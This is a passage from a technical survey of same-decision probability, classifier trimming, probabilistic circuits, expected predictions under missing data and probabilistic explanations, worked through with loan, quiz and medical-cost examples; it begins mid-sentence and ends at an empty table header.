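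High agreement is easy to get when one decision is much more common than the other, and here the ideal classifier rejects 90% of papers. Even a positive verdict from the first reviewer raises the probability that a paper is good only to 0.47, so an organiser who reads only that review rejects every paper and agrees with the ideal classifier 90% of the time.

### Trimming a classifier

Choi and Van den Broeck (2018), in *On Robust Trimming of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, also let the threshold change. Trimming a classifier means keeping only the features that fit a budget and choosing a new threshold T′, so that the smaller classifier behaves as much like the original as possible. The measure of success is the expected classification agreement (ECA):

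ECA = Σ_f [the original with threshold T and the trimmed classifier with T′ agree on f] × Pr(f)

The sum runs over all complete inputs f. If T′ = T, this is the expected SDP.

One example is a quiz with three questions on a subject that only 10% of students have mastered. The instructor passes anyone whose probability of mastery is at least 0.07. To pass, a student must therefore answer question 1 and at least one of questions 2 and 3 correctly, which is the same decision function as the bank's. About 32% of students pass.

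Suppose the instructor keeps only question 3. The probability of mastery is 0.18 after a correct answer and 0.08 after a wrong one. Both exceed the old threshold of 0.07, so everyone passes and the agreement is just 32%. With a threshold of 0.15, only students who answer correctly pass, and the agreement rises to 75%. Keeping questions 1 and 3 with a threshold of 0.10 gives 91%. Keeping questions 2 and 3 with a threshold of 0.30 gives 68%, the same as failing everyone.

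For a given set of features, the best threshold is fairly easy to find. Any value above 0.08 and up to 0.18 gives the same one-question quiz, so the program only has to test a limited number of thresholds. It sorts the possible combinations of answers by probability of mastery, moves the threshold past them one at a time and records the best agreement.

Choosing the features is harder because n features have 2ⁿ subsets. Choi and Van den Broeck use branch-and-bound search, which decides whether to keep or drop each feature in turn and abandons a branch once nothing in it can beat the best result so far. The upper limit on a branch's agreement comes from an idealised classifier that has no threshold and, for each combination of feature values, gives whichever answer the original classifier is more likely to give. No trimmed classifier with the same features can agree with the original more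 often, and adding features never lowers the idealised classifier's agreement. The program therefore calculates the limit using all features not yet dropped. If the limit is 0.95 and the search has already found 0.97, it abandons the branch. For naive Bayes, there is always a threshold at which the trimmed classifier agrees with the original exactly as often as the idealised one with the same features.

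One experiment trained naive Bayes classifiers on medical datasets and allowed the use of half the features. It compared the subset with the highest ECA to the subset that was most accurate in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest.

| Dataset | Criterion for choosing features | Agreement with the original on test data | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
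| pima (diabetes) | agreement | 98.6% | 71.2% |
| pima (diabetes) | accuracy | 94.5% | 72.6% |
| heart (heart disease) | agreement | 92.5% | 84.9% |
| heart (heart disease) | accuracy | 90.6% | 79.3% |

On the heart data, choosing features to match the original classifier gave better accuracy than choosing them for accuracy. Choi and Van den Broeck suggest that choosing by accuracy overfitted the training data. The heart percentages are all multiples of 1/53, so the 5.7-point gap may amount to three patients, although Choi and Van den Broeck report the same advantage on most random splits. A trimmed classifier also repeats the original's mistakes. About a fifth of the candidate subsets were more accurate than the original pima classifier, so there was less reason to imitate it.

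Trimming a 16-feature classifier to at most a third of its features took about 7 minutes, half as long as an earlier method that kept the threshold fixed. With 19 features, trimming took 73 minutes, and the earlier method did not finish.

### Why the SDP is hard to compute

In a general Bayesian network, the SDP contains one counting problem inside another. Testing whether Pr(d | e, h) ≥ T for a single h can require a sum over exponentially many assignments to the network's other variables. Computing the SDP involves this test for every h, and each unknown yes/no feature doubles the number of possible h. Because of this nesting, the problem is PP^PP-complete, as Choi, Xue and Darwiche proved. Chen and colleagues showed that an older criterion, the value of a whole set of further observations, is equally hard to compute.

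The inner test is easy in a naive Bayes classifier because it only requires adding up the features' weights. But the outer sum remains, and Chen and colleagues proved that computing the SDP is still NP-hard. Their proof uses the partition problem, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

For each number c, the proof creates a feature that adds c to the classifier's total if it is positive and subtracts c if it is negative. Both classes start out equally likely, and the features are set up so that any total is as likely as its negative. If the numbers can't be split into two groups with equal sums, the total is never 0, so it is 1 or more with probability exactly 1/2. If they can, the total is sometimes 0, and the probability that it is 1 or more falls below 1/2. For example, this probability is 0.44 for the numbers 1, 2 and 3,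 which have the split 1 + 2 = 3, and 0.5 for 1, 2 and 4, which have no equal split. With logarithms to base 2, a total of 1 corresponds to T = 2/3, so computing the SDP at that threshold shows whether a split exists.

If the weights are small whole numbers, compiling the classifier into a decision diagram avoids this difficulty, and computing the SDP then takes time proportional to the diagram's size.

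### Exact algorithms and bounds

Chen and colleagues' algorithm reveals the unknown features one at a time and stops when the remaining ones cannot change the decision. In their example, the decision threshold is a total of 0, the first feature adds 3.0 if positive, and each of the other two can subtract at most 1.22. If the first feature is positive, the total is at least 3.0 − 2.44 = 0.56, so the algorithm counts all four remaining combinations at once. On a naive Bayes network with 30 unknown features and 1.6 billion combinations, it took at most 15.5 seconds, while listing every combination did not finish in 20 minutes. It is slowest when the current posterior is close to the threshold.

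For other Bayesian networks, the algorithm treats groups of unknown features as single features if the groups are independent given the class and the evidence. It solved over 70% of random networks with 100 variables, 25 of them in the query, within two hours. The algorithm can skip much less work if the features do not separate into such groups.

Darwiche notes that translating such problems into logic is now common. Choi and colleagues compile the network into a sentential decision diagram whose variable order starts with the features to be observed, followed by the remaining features and then all other variables. This order separates the two nested sums, and two passes through the diagram give the expected SDP in time proportional to the diagram's size, though that size can be exponential. On a network with 203 variables, choosing the best three or fewer of ten features took 6.7 seconds,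 including compilation, compared with 106 seconds for listing all combinations. In *Encoding Probabilistic Graphical Models into Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability*, Hsieh and Jiang instead turn the query into a logical formula in which some variables take random values. Their solver handled several problems that existing tools for Bayesian networks could not.

A lower bound is often cheaper than the exact value. Choi, Xue and Darwiche derived one from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its average, but it can be weak. Wang and colleagues give another for positive decisions:

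SDP ≥ (EP − T) / (U − T)

Here EP, the expected prediction, is the average score over the unknown features, and U is the highest score still possible. If the bank knows only Income, the bound is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70, while the true SDP is 0.85. In the intrusion example, with T = 0.55 and positive readings from sensors 1 and 2, the bound is only 0.19, while the true SDP is 0.53.

### Close calls and high stakes

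Wang and colleagues object that the SDP does not reflect how far the score is from the threshold. Network B's decision has an SDP of 1, but the final probability could be as low as 0.509. The SDP would also be 1 if the final probability were certain to be 0.99, and a doctor deciding whether to operate would want to know the difference. The threshold is often a matter of judgement, and Renooij (2018), in *Same-Decision Probability*, studies how changing it affects the SDP.

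The SDP also doesn't measure how much a change of decision would be worth. Chen and colleagues describe a firm that can invest $5 million in a start-up or earn $500,000 by leaving the money in the bank. In two versions of the example, the bank is the better choice on current information, but learning more about the start-up and its competitors would raise the expected profit to $1.18 million. The decision to use the bank has an SDP of 60% in one version and 99% in the other, where investing is better only in a rare case with a very large payoff. They present the SDP as useful to a cautious firm, which may not want to pay for information that probably won't change its decision. But a firm that cares only about expected profit should pay up to $680,000 for the information in both versions, even when the SDP is 99%.

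For explanations, Wang and colleagues prefer to maximise the expected prediction, which reflects the classifier's confidence. Some models can compute it efficiently even where the same-decision probability (SDP) is intractable.

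## Which models can answer such questions quickly?

The time needed to compute an SDP or an expected prediction depends on both the classifier and the feature distribution. The bank's original distribution is easy to work with because it leaves out correlations, such as that between income and debt. Probabilistic circuits can express such correlations, and one can still use them to answer many questions exactly in time proportional to their size.

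### Sums and products

A probabilistic circuit is a network with three kinds of node. An input node gives the probability of a feature's value. A product node multiplies its inputs. A sum node takes a weighted average of its inputs:

S(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ Nᵢ(x)

Here Nᵢ(x) is the value of the i-th input for applicant x, and the weights θᵢ are never negative and add up to 1. The calculation starts at the input nodes and ends at an output node, whose value is Pr(x).

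Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, compares this to building with Lego blocks, because every node is itself a small distribution. A product node treats its inputs as independent, and correlations come from the sum nodes, which mix different distributions. Suppose the bank's applicants come equally from a better-off group and a worse-off group, and the bank can't see who belongs to which:

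| Group | Weight | Income | LowDebt | LongHistory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-off | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Worse-off | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This circuit has one product node per group and a sum node on top. For applicant (1,1,1), the products are 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405 and 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075, so the output is 0.24. It was 0.21 when the features were independent.

If a feature is unknown, one sets its input nodes to 1 and runs the same calculation. The probability of a steady income is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.7 for low debt and 0.5 for a long history, so each feature is as common as before.

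The probability of having both an income and low debt is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.48. Since 60% of applicants have an income, 0.48 / 0.6 = 80% of those applicants have low debt, compared with 70% of all applicants. If the bank knows only that someone has an income, this correlation raises the SDP of a provisional approval from 0.85 to 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

One can also build the known income into the circuit. Multiplying each group's weight by the probability of that income in the group gives 0.45 and 0.15, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25, so an applicant with that income is three times as likely to come from the better-off group as from the other. Peharz shows that the same update works at every sum node in a larger circuit and produces a new circuit for the remaining features.

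### Four structural conditions

Setting unknown inputs to 1 does not work in every network of sums and products. Suppose a product node multiplies an input for "Income = 1" by an input for "Income = 0". No applicant has both values, so the correct result is 0, but setting both inputs to 1 gives 1.

Decomposability rules this out by requiring the inputs of a product node to cover different features. Smoothness requires the inputs of a sum node to cover the same features. *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference* (Vergari, Choi and colleagues, 2021) states that these two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for computing any marginal probability in a single pass. Smoothness is easier to satisfy, because a program can add the missing features in polynomial time.

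Determinism requires that, for any complete input, at most one of the terms added at each sum node is above zero. Every sum then equals its largest term, which makes the most probable complete input easy to find. The bank's circuit is not deterministic, since any applicant could come from either group. Taking the larger term for (1,1,1) would give 0.2025 instead of 0.24, and in a bigger circuit such errors could lead to the wrong answer. Without determinism, finding the most probable complete input is NP-complete, according to *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (2023).

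Two circuits are compatible if product nodes that cover the same features split them in the same way in both circuits, if necessary after some rearrangement. For example, if one circuit separates Income from LowDebt and LongHistory, the other must be able to do so too. An algorithm can multiply compatible circuits piece by piece.

Vergari and colleagues worked out which conditions make each basic operation tractable, and how hard the operation is without them:

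| Operation | Sufficient condition | Difficulty without it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two circuits | Compatible | #P-hard |
| Take a circuit's logarithm | Smooth, decomposable, deterministic | #P-hard without determinism |
| Compute a distribution's entropy (its average uncertainty) | Smooth, decomposable, deterministic | coNP-hard without determinism |
| Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) | Compatible, both deterministic | #P-hard without determinism |
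| Take a circuit's exponential | The circuit is a plain weighted sum of the features | #P-hard |

A complicated query is a chain of such operations, so one can check whether it is tractable by checking the conditions for each operation in turn. Vergari and colleagues tested this on circuits learned from 20 real datasets. Most calculations took less than a second. The slowest, a Kullback–Leibler divergence for a DNA dataset, took 65 seconds and produced a circuit with more than 3 million edges. An existing program written only for that divergence took 220 seconds on the same dataset but was up to ten times faster on smaller circuits.

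### Expected predictions

The expected prediction of a score f, given the known features y, is its average over every combination m of values for the unknown ones:

EP(y) = Σₘ f(y, m) × Pr(m | y)

For the bank's 0-or-1 score, the expected prediction given Income = 1 is the same as the SDP, 0.90.

The usual alternative is imputation, which fills each gap with a plausible value, such as the feature's average, and runs the classifier once. Khosravi (2023), in *Applications of Probabilistic Reasoning in Trustworthy AI*, objects that even accurate imputation ignores the other ways to fill the gap. Filling in averages gives the exact expected prediction when the score is a weighted sum of independent features. But logistic regression, a common classifier, treats such a sum as the logarithm of the odds and converts it into a probability with an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid. Suppose an applicant's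 log-odds are 0 or 4, depending on a missing feature that is equally likely to be yes or no. The probabilities are 0.50 and 0.98, so the expected prediction is 0.74. Mean imputation uses log-odds of 2 and gives 0.88, which is much too confident.

The exact calculation can be hard even for simple models. Khosravi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *What to Expect of Classifiers?*, proved that it is NP-hard for logistic regression with a naive Bayes feature distribution, although each model is quick to use on its own. Their proof starts from the SDP, which is already NP-hard to compute for naive Bayes:

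1. Write the naive Bayes classifier as a logistic regression, which is always possible.
2. Shift the log-odds so that the decision threshold is at 0.
3. Multiply the log-odds by a very large number. The sigmoid becomes almost a step, with outputs close to 0 or 1.
4. The expected prediction is now almost exactly the probability of a positive decision, so a fast method for expected predictions would also be a fast method for the SDP.

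If the classifier and the feature distribution come from the same joint model, the expected prediction is the posterior probability Pr(c | y), which naive Bayes computes in linear time. Khosravi and colleagues therefore look for a naive Bayes model that agrees with a given logistic regression on every complete input. There are infinitely many, so they choose the one that makes the observed feature data most probable.

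The choice of model affects the expected prediction. In their example, two naive Bayes models match the same two-feature classifier on all four inputs. When only the second feature is known and equals 1, the expected prediction is 0.47 under one model and 0.35 under the other.

### Averaging one circuit over another

Naive Bayes is often too simple to describe the features well. *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions* (Khosravi, Choi and colleagues, 2019) uses two more flexible models: a probabilistic circuit for the features and a regression circuit for the score. A regression circuit consists of AND and OR gates, with a number φ attached to each input of an OR gate. An OR gate outputs the score of its one true input plus that input's φ, and an AND gate adds the scores of its two inputs.

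Their algorithm works through matching pairs of nodes, with n from the distribution and m from the score. Let E(n, m) be the average score of m under n, counting it as 0 when m is false, and let Pr(n, m) be the probability that m is true. There are three rules:

- For a sum node and an OR gate, E(n, m) = Σᵢ θᵢ Σⱼ [E(i, j) + φⱼ Pr(i, j)], where i and j run over their inputs.
- For a product node and an AND gate, E(n, m) = Pr(left pair) × E(right pair) + Pr(right pair) × E(left pair).
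- For the simplest nodes, the algorithm only has to check whether their feature values agree.

The bank's rule fits this form if φ is 1 on each of the two routes to approval for people with an income (low debt, or higher debt with a long history) and 0 everywhere else. In the better-off group, the average score over debt and history is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and multiplying by the 0.9 probability of an income gives 0.855. The same steps give 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 for the worse-off group, so the overall approval rate is 0.54. If the bank knows that the applicant has an income, the group weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the result is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.90, as before.

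The algorithm saves the result for each pair, so its running time grows at most with the product of the two circuits' sizes. Both circuits must split the features according to the same plan, which is a strict form of compatibility. Khosravi and colleagues proved that without a shared plan the problem is #P-hard. Their proof starts with a logical formula made of clauses and creates a separate copy of each variable for every clause it appears in. The distribution groups the copies by variable and makes them agree, while the score groups them by clause and checks whether each clause is true. Both circuits are small, but the expected score is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula, so computing it is equivalent to counting the formula's solutions.

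### Approximating a classifier's expected prediction

A regression circuit becomes a classifier when a sigmoid turns its score into a probability. This makes computing the expected prediction NP-hard again, even with a shared plan, because logistic regression with naive Bayes is a special case. The sigmoid contains an exponential, the operation Vergari and colleagues found hardest to make tractable.

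But the algorithm can still compute the exact moments of the score before the sigmoid. The k-th moment is the average of the score's k-th power, and computing it multiplies the bound on the running time by k². Khosravi and colleagues replace the sigmoid σ with the first few terms of a Taylor series, which approximates a curve near a chosen point. Around the average score μ, the first terms give

EP ≈ σ(μ) + ½ σ″(μ) × variance

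where σ″ measures how the sigmoid bends. For the applicant whose log-odds are 0 or 4, the average is 2 and the variance is 4. Using only the average gives 0.88, the same error as mean imputation. Adding the variance brings the estimate down to 0.72, close to the true 0.74. If the possible scores are spread widely enough, however, the series does not converge, and adding more terms can make the estimate worse.

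### Decision trees and forests

Decision trees are simpler because every complete input reaches exactly one leaf. Khosravi, Vergari and colleagues (2020), in *Handling Missing Data in Decision Trees*, compute the expected prediction by adding up the leaves:

EP(y) = Σ (leaf value × probability of the leaf's path together with y) / Pr(y)

Suppose the bank's tree tests Income, then LowDebt, then LongHistory. Two leaves lead to approval, one for applicants with an income and low debt, and the other for applicants with an income, higher debt and a long history. Under the two-group circuit, 48% of applicants reach the first leaf and 6% reach the second. Given an income, the expected prediction is (0.48 + 0.06) / 0.6 = 0.90. The method needs only one marginal probability per leaf, so any smooth and decomposable circuit works, however it splits the features.

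If the leaves contain yes/no decisions, this calculation also gives the SDP, so the SDP is tractable for a single tree, unlike for naive Bayes. A forest's expected vote is also easy to compute, because it is the average of its trees' expected predictions. But the probability that the vote passes a threshold depends on how the trees' votes vary together, which can't be recovered from their separate averages.

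Sometimes a tree can classify an applicant with missing values without using a probability distribution. If the bank's tree started with LowDebt, it could not evaluate the first test for an applicant with no income and unknown debt, even though the bank would refuse them whatever their debt. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) rewrites a tree as a logical formula that identifies all such cases, so a program only has to estimate missing values when they could change the decision.

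### Experiments with missing data

Khosravi, Liang and colleagues tested their matched naive Bayes models by training logistic regressions on complete data and then deleting random features from the test examples. The table compares them with mean imputation on three datasets: CovType (types of forest cover), Adult (census records) and Splice (DNA sequences). The scores are weighted F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalizes both false alarms and missed cases.

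| Dataset | Method | 20% missing | 40% missing | 60% missing | 80% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CovType | mean imputation | 64.0 | 58.0 | 52.2 | 46.3 |
| CovType | expected prediction | 66.1 | 61.7 | 56.9 | 51.7 |
| Adult | mean imputation | 82.9 | 79.8 | 75.3 | 70.7 |
| Adult | expected prediction | 83.4 | 81.2 | 77.9 | 73.5 |
| Splice | mean imputation | 91.8 | 82.3 | 66.2 | 45.7 |
| Splice | expected prediction | 93.3 | 87.2 | 76.6 | 59.1 |

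The advantage is small when few features are missing and reaches 13 points on Splice. Filling gaps with the median, minimum or maximum did no better than the expected prediction, except on Adult with 80% of features missing, where the minimum and maximum both scored 76.0.

The method that classified better sometimes matched the original classifier less closely. On the Splice dataset with 80% of values missing, mean imputation had a much lower F1 score but reproduced the logistic regression's full-data probabilities slightly better, with a cross entropy (a measure of mismatch) of 92.3 compared with 94.0.

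Khosravi, Choi and colleagues ran their circuit experiments on four regression datasets and two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion (clothing). One baseline was MICE, a popular method that repeatedly predicts each missing feature from the others. Another filled in the missing features with their most probable combination of values according to the circuit. Expected predictions were more accurate than the baselines overall. On the images, even the crudest approximation, which uses only the average score, was more accurate than the baselines. The most-probable-values method also did very well on the images, which suggests that much of the benefit came from a good feature distribution.

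They also timed the regression experiments, and included a sampling method that draws random completions from the circuit:

| Dataset | Learning the circuit, once | Expected prediction | MICE | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (age of shellfish) | 82 s | 20 s | 43 s | 117 s |
| Delta (aircraft control) | 53 s | 24 s | 27 s | 126 s |
| Insurance (medical costs) | 40 s | 13 s | 11 s | 20 s |
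| Elevators (aircraft control) | 2,105 s | 31 s | 364 s | 994 s |

On Elevators, computing expected predictions was almost twelve times as fast as using MICE, but learning the circuit took 35 minutes, so at these speeds the circuit saves time overall only from the seventh run onward.

Khosravi, Vergari and colleagues tested expected predictions for trees on the Insurance data, using XGBoost, a popular program for building forests. When values were missing only after training, expected predictions had lower errors than median imputation and XGBoost's own method. The comparison put XGBoost's method at a disadvantage, because it normally learns from gaps in the training data which branch to take when a value is missing. The training data had no gaps, so it always took the first branch.

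When the training data also had gaps, the two methods were about equally accurate with up to 40% of values missing. Adjusting the leaf values to minimize the expected error did significantly better than both. For squared error, the best leaf value is the average outcome of the training examples, each weighted by its probability of reaching that leaf.

All these experiments deleted values completely at random. In real data, values are often not missing at random. For example, an applicant with large debts may prefer to leave a question about debt blank. Peharz points out that in such cases the model also has to represent why values are missing.

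### How a model treats subgroups

Expected predictions can also show how a model treats different groups of people. One fixes the features that define a group and averages the predictions over the other features. Khosravi, Choi and colleagues did this for a model of yearly medical costs in the United States. It predicted an average of $31,355 for smokers and $8,741 for non-smokers, a difference of $22,614. The averages for women and men were $14,170 and $13,196, a difference of $974. The researchers take the smaller gap between the sexes as a reassuring sign, but it does not settle whether the model is fair, since women and men in the data may also differ in age or smoking habits.

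The second moment shows how much predictions vary within a group. For female smokers with one child, the average prediction was $30,974 in the southeast and $27,250 in the southwest. The standard deviations differed more in relative terms, at $11,229 and $7,717.

Only four people in the data matched the southeastern description, and only three matched the southwestern one. Khosravi and colleagues present the circuit's ability to answer anyway as an advantage, since simple averages would be unreliable. But the circuit's answer depends on patterns it learned mostly from other people, and seven cases are too few to check it. Some later methods retrain circuits to allow for errors in the learned distribution.

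### What the conditions cost

Probabilistic circuits can approximate any distribution, but Peharz notes that some distributions with a compact graphical model, such as a Bayesian network, need an exponentially large circuit. According to *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), compiling a logical formula into a circuit can also produce an exponentially large one.

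Each further condition makes more queries tractable but can also make the circuit larger. The bank's circuit becomes deterministic if it splits applicants by Income instead of by hidden group. Of the 60% with an income, 80% have low debt, and of the 40% without one, 55% do. The new circuit is as small as the original only because there are so few features. A fast method that could always find a deterministic version would also solve the NP-complete problem of finding the most probable input.

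Compatibility also restricts circuits, because all their products must follow one plan for splitting the features. Vergari and colleagues show that a circuit compatible with every smooth and decomposable circuit must be a single mixture of distributions with fully independent features, like the bank's two groups. Forests that add up their trees' outputs can take this form, which is why their expected predictions can be computed quickly for so many feature distributions.

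As a model of the features, however, a single mixture can be much larger than necessary. For example, if there are ten independent pairs of yes/no features and the two features in each pair always agree, a layered circuit needs one small sum node per pair, with 20 simple branches in total. A single mixture needs a component for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, because any component that allowed both values for a pair would also allow its two features to disagree.

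Much recent work tries to make circuits larger while keeping them smooth and decomposable. The circuits in *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) have both properties by construction, so training can change their weights freely without making marginals intractable.

In *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation needed for large layers of sum nodes by replacing each layer's weight matrix with a product of matrices that consist mostly of zeros. A full 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has about a million weights, while two factors made of 32 × 32 blocks have 65,536 in total. Their circuits set records for tractable models on the text benchmarks Text8 and LM1B and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They also matched the performance of earlier circuits with much less training computation.

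Training remains difficult. Expectation-maximization, a standard method, goes through the entire dataset before each weight update, which is impractical for large datasets. Versions that use small batches of data existed, but Liu and Van den Broeck (2025) argue in *Rethinking Probabilistic Circuit Parameter Learning* that it was unclear what those versions were optimizing. They derive a version with a clear objective, though their experiments are preliminary.

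Another approach uses a circuit for only part of a model. *Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits* (Braun, Sidheekh and Vergari, 2025) presents an autoencoder, a model that compresses data and then reconstructs it. A circuit does the compression and a neural network does the reconstruction. The circuit can handle any pattern of missing values, and the combined model coped with missing data better than purely neural autoencoders. However, the exact probability calculations apply only to the circuit, not to the neural network's reconstruction.

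## How can a decision be explained by a few features with a stated probability?

A sufficient reason allows no exceptions, whereas a probabilistic explanation allows them up to a stated limit. Suppose a classifier gives the input x the decision d, and let z be some of the feature values in x. Then z is a probabilistic explanation at level δ if

Pr(decision = d | z) ≥ δ

Researchers also call z a δ-relevant set and the probability on the left its precision. This precision is the same-decision probability (SDP) of the final decision when only z is known.

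For the approved applicant (1,1,1), Income has a precision of 0.85. At δ = 0.85, the bank can therefore explain the approval with Income alone, whereas a guarantee requires a second feature. At δ = 0.9, the shortest explanations again have two features.

Dropping one feature out of three hardly matters, but more can be dropped when a classifier has more features. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) points out that k features with c possible values each have cᵏ combinations, so every extra feature strains the reader's working memory. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) use the psychologist George Miller's figure of seven items, plus or minus two, as a rough limit on what a person can take in. The 452-pixel explanations of handwritten digits described earlier far exceed this limit.

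### Adding a true fact can weaken an explanation

The bank also approves applicant (1,0,1), who has an income, high debt and a long history. The possible explanations have these precisions:

| Known features | Precision |
|---|---|
| none | 0.51 |
| Income = 1 | 0.85 |
| Income = 1, LowDebt = 0 | 0.50 |
| Income = 1, LongHistory = 1 | 1 |
| LowDebt = 0, LongHistory = 1 | 0.60 |
| all three | 1 |

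Adding the high debt to Income lowers the precision from 0.85 to 0.50. The debt is a true fact about this applicant, but it counts against approval, and someone who knows only these two facts can't tell whether a long history makes up for it. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2021) explains that dropping a feature lets in more inputs with the same decision and more inputs overall, so the ratio between the two can rise or fall. A set of features that guarantees the decision still guarantees it when more of the applicant's features are added.

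This makes it harder to say when an explanation is as short as it should be. There are three versions of "minimal", from the weakest to the strictest:

- A locally minimal explanation falls below δ if any single feature is removed.
- A subset-minimal explanation contains no smaller explanation that reaches δ.
- A smallest explanation has as few features as any explanation of the decision that reaches δ.

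For explanations that guarantee the decision, locally minimal and subset-minimal mean the same thing. For probabilistic explanations they can differ. Suppose a classifier accepts a form when two yes/no answers match, and 90% of people answer yes to each question, independently. It accepts a form with two noes. Both answers together guarantee this, but either one alone gives a precision of 0.1, the probability that the other answer is also no. The pair is therefore locally minimal at δ = 0.8. With no answers known, however, the precision is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the empty explanation already reaches δ and the pair is not subset-minimal.

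The simple method for finding a sufficient reason, which tries to remove each feature once, can also fail by keeping an unnecessary feature. Suppose it tries LongHistory first for applicant (1,0,1) at δ = 0.85. Removing LongHistory leaves a precision of 0.50, so it stays. Without LowDebt, the other two features still guarantee the decision, so LowDebt is removed. Removing Income as well would leave 0.60, so Income stays, and the method returns {Income, LongHistory}. But with LowDebt gone, LongHistory could now be removed too. Izza and colleagues describe the result of a single pass as locally minimal, but this example shows that it need not be. Repeating the pass until nothing changes would fix the problem. In practice, they first try the features whose removal reduces precision least, and for this applicant that order finds Income alone.

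Another option is to change the measure. Izza and colleagues consider the probability that a random input both matches the explanation and receives a different decision. Adding a feature to the explanation can only reduce the number of matching inputs, so this probability never rises, which makes a subset-minimal explanation easier to find. However, an explanation can get a good, low score simply because few inputs match it. For (1,0,1), Income scores 0.09, the share of applicants who have an income and are refused. High debt and a long history together get a better score, 0.06, even though the bank approves only 60% of applicants with that combination.

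### Choosing the most informative features

The user of a probabilistic explanation has to choose δ, and the best value isn't obvious. Wang and colleagues instead let the user limit the number of features to k. Their method, probabilistic sufficient explanations, looks for the features z that maximise the expected prediction EP(z), the average score over the unknown features. If several sets tie, it takes the one with the highest probability Pr(z).

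For applicant (1,1,1) and the bank's 0-or-1 score, k = 1 gives Income, with an expected prediction of 0.85. With k = 2, {Income, LowDebt} and {Income, LongHistory} both give an expected prediction of 1. The tie-break selects {Income, LowDebt} because 42% of applicants have both of its features, while 30% have an income and a long history. The result is the same with k = 3, because all three features also give an expected prediction of 1 but only 21% of applicants have all of them. A set of facts is never more probable than any of its subsets, so the tie-break removes features that don't raise the expected prediction.

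The method includes a feature even if it raises the expected prediction by only 0.001, as long as the explanation has fewer than k features. The length of an explanation therefore depends almost entirely on k. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on census data, explanations with a limit of four features had 3.96 on average.

Trying every set of up to k features would take too long, so they use beam search, which keeps only the b most promising sets of each size:

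1. Start with the empty set.
2. Extend each set in the beam by one unused feature, in every possible way.
3. Compute the expected prediction and the probability of each new set, and keep the best b.
4. Repeat until the sets have k features, recording the best explanation found.

With n features, each round examines at most n × b sets, so the search needs on the order of n × k × b queries. For an image of 784 pixels with k = 30 and b = 5, the search examines at most 117,600 sets, whereas there are about 10⁵⁴ ways to choose 30 pixels. It also produces an explanation of every size up to k, so the user can see how much each extra feature contributes.

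However, beam search can miss the best explanation. In the form example, each of the two "no" answers is a very poor explanation alone, but together they are a perfect one. If the form had other questions, a narrow beam could discard both answers before combining them.

### A lower bound on the SDP

Maximising the expected prediction is not the same as maximising the chance that the decision stands, but the lower bound given earlier, SDP ≥ (EP − T) / (U − T), connects the two. To derive it, take a positive decision. The final score is at most U, the highest score still possible, if the decision stands, and below the threshold T if it does not, so

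EP ≤ SDP × U + (1 − SDP) × T

Subtracting T from both sides gives EP − T ≤ SDP × (U − T), and dividing by U − T gives the bound. The inequality is strict whenever the decision could still change. Suppose the bank's classifier scores everyone it approves at 0.9 and everyone it refuses at 0.2, with T = 0.5. If only Income is known, the expected prediction is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.795. The bound is 0.295 / 0.4 = 0.7375, which is below the true SDP of 0.85.

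The bound falls short because it is calculated as if every refused applicant scored just below the threshold. If refused applicants scored 0.49 instead of 0.2, the bound would rise to 0.846. Wang and colleagues prove that no better bound is possible from EP, T and U alone. U can also be hard to find. For a forest, they add up the highest leaf value that each tree could still contribute, even though those leaves may require contradictory feature values. This makes U too high and the bound weaker, but in their image experiment the bound still gave useful guarantees for some of the larger explanations.

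A higher expected prediction can go with a lower SDP. For example, one explanation might lead to a final score of 0.99 with probability 0.8 and of 0.4 otherwise, while another always leads to 0.6. The expected predictions are 0.872 and 0.6, so Wang and colleagues' method would choose the first, even though it leaves a 20% chance that the decision flips and the second leaves none. Which explanation is better depends on whether the user cares about the decision or about the classifier's confidence. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) addresses the same conflict for sufficient reasons, which guarantee the class but may cover inputs on which the classifier is barely confident. It proposes explanations that also take account of confidence.

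### Anchors and two experiments

The main competing method in these experiments is Anchors, which works with any classifier. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines an anchor as a rule, such as "has an income and low debt", under which the classifier very probably keeps its decision. The method creates altered copies of the input that still satisfy the rule and runs the classifier on them. It accepts the rule if the share of copies that receive the same decision appears large enough. In a user study, people who saw anchors predicted a classifier's behaviour on new inputs more precisely and with less effort than people who saw linear explanations or no explanations.

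Anchors doesn't use the classifier's internals, so it can explain models far too large for exact methods. But *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that Anchors estimates precision from samples instead of computing it from the model, and calls the approach heuristic.

Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on a forest of six trees that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 5s with 98.6% accuracy. Learning a probabilistic circuit as the feature distribution took about 35 minutes. They then explained 50 random test images, with a target precision of 0.95 for Anchors.

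| Explanation | Average SDP | Average strength of the expected log-odds |
|---|---|---|
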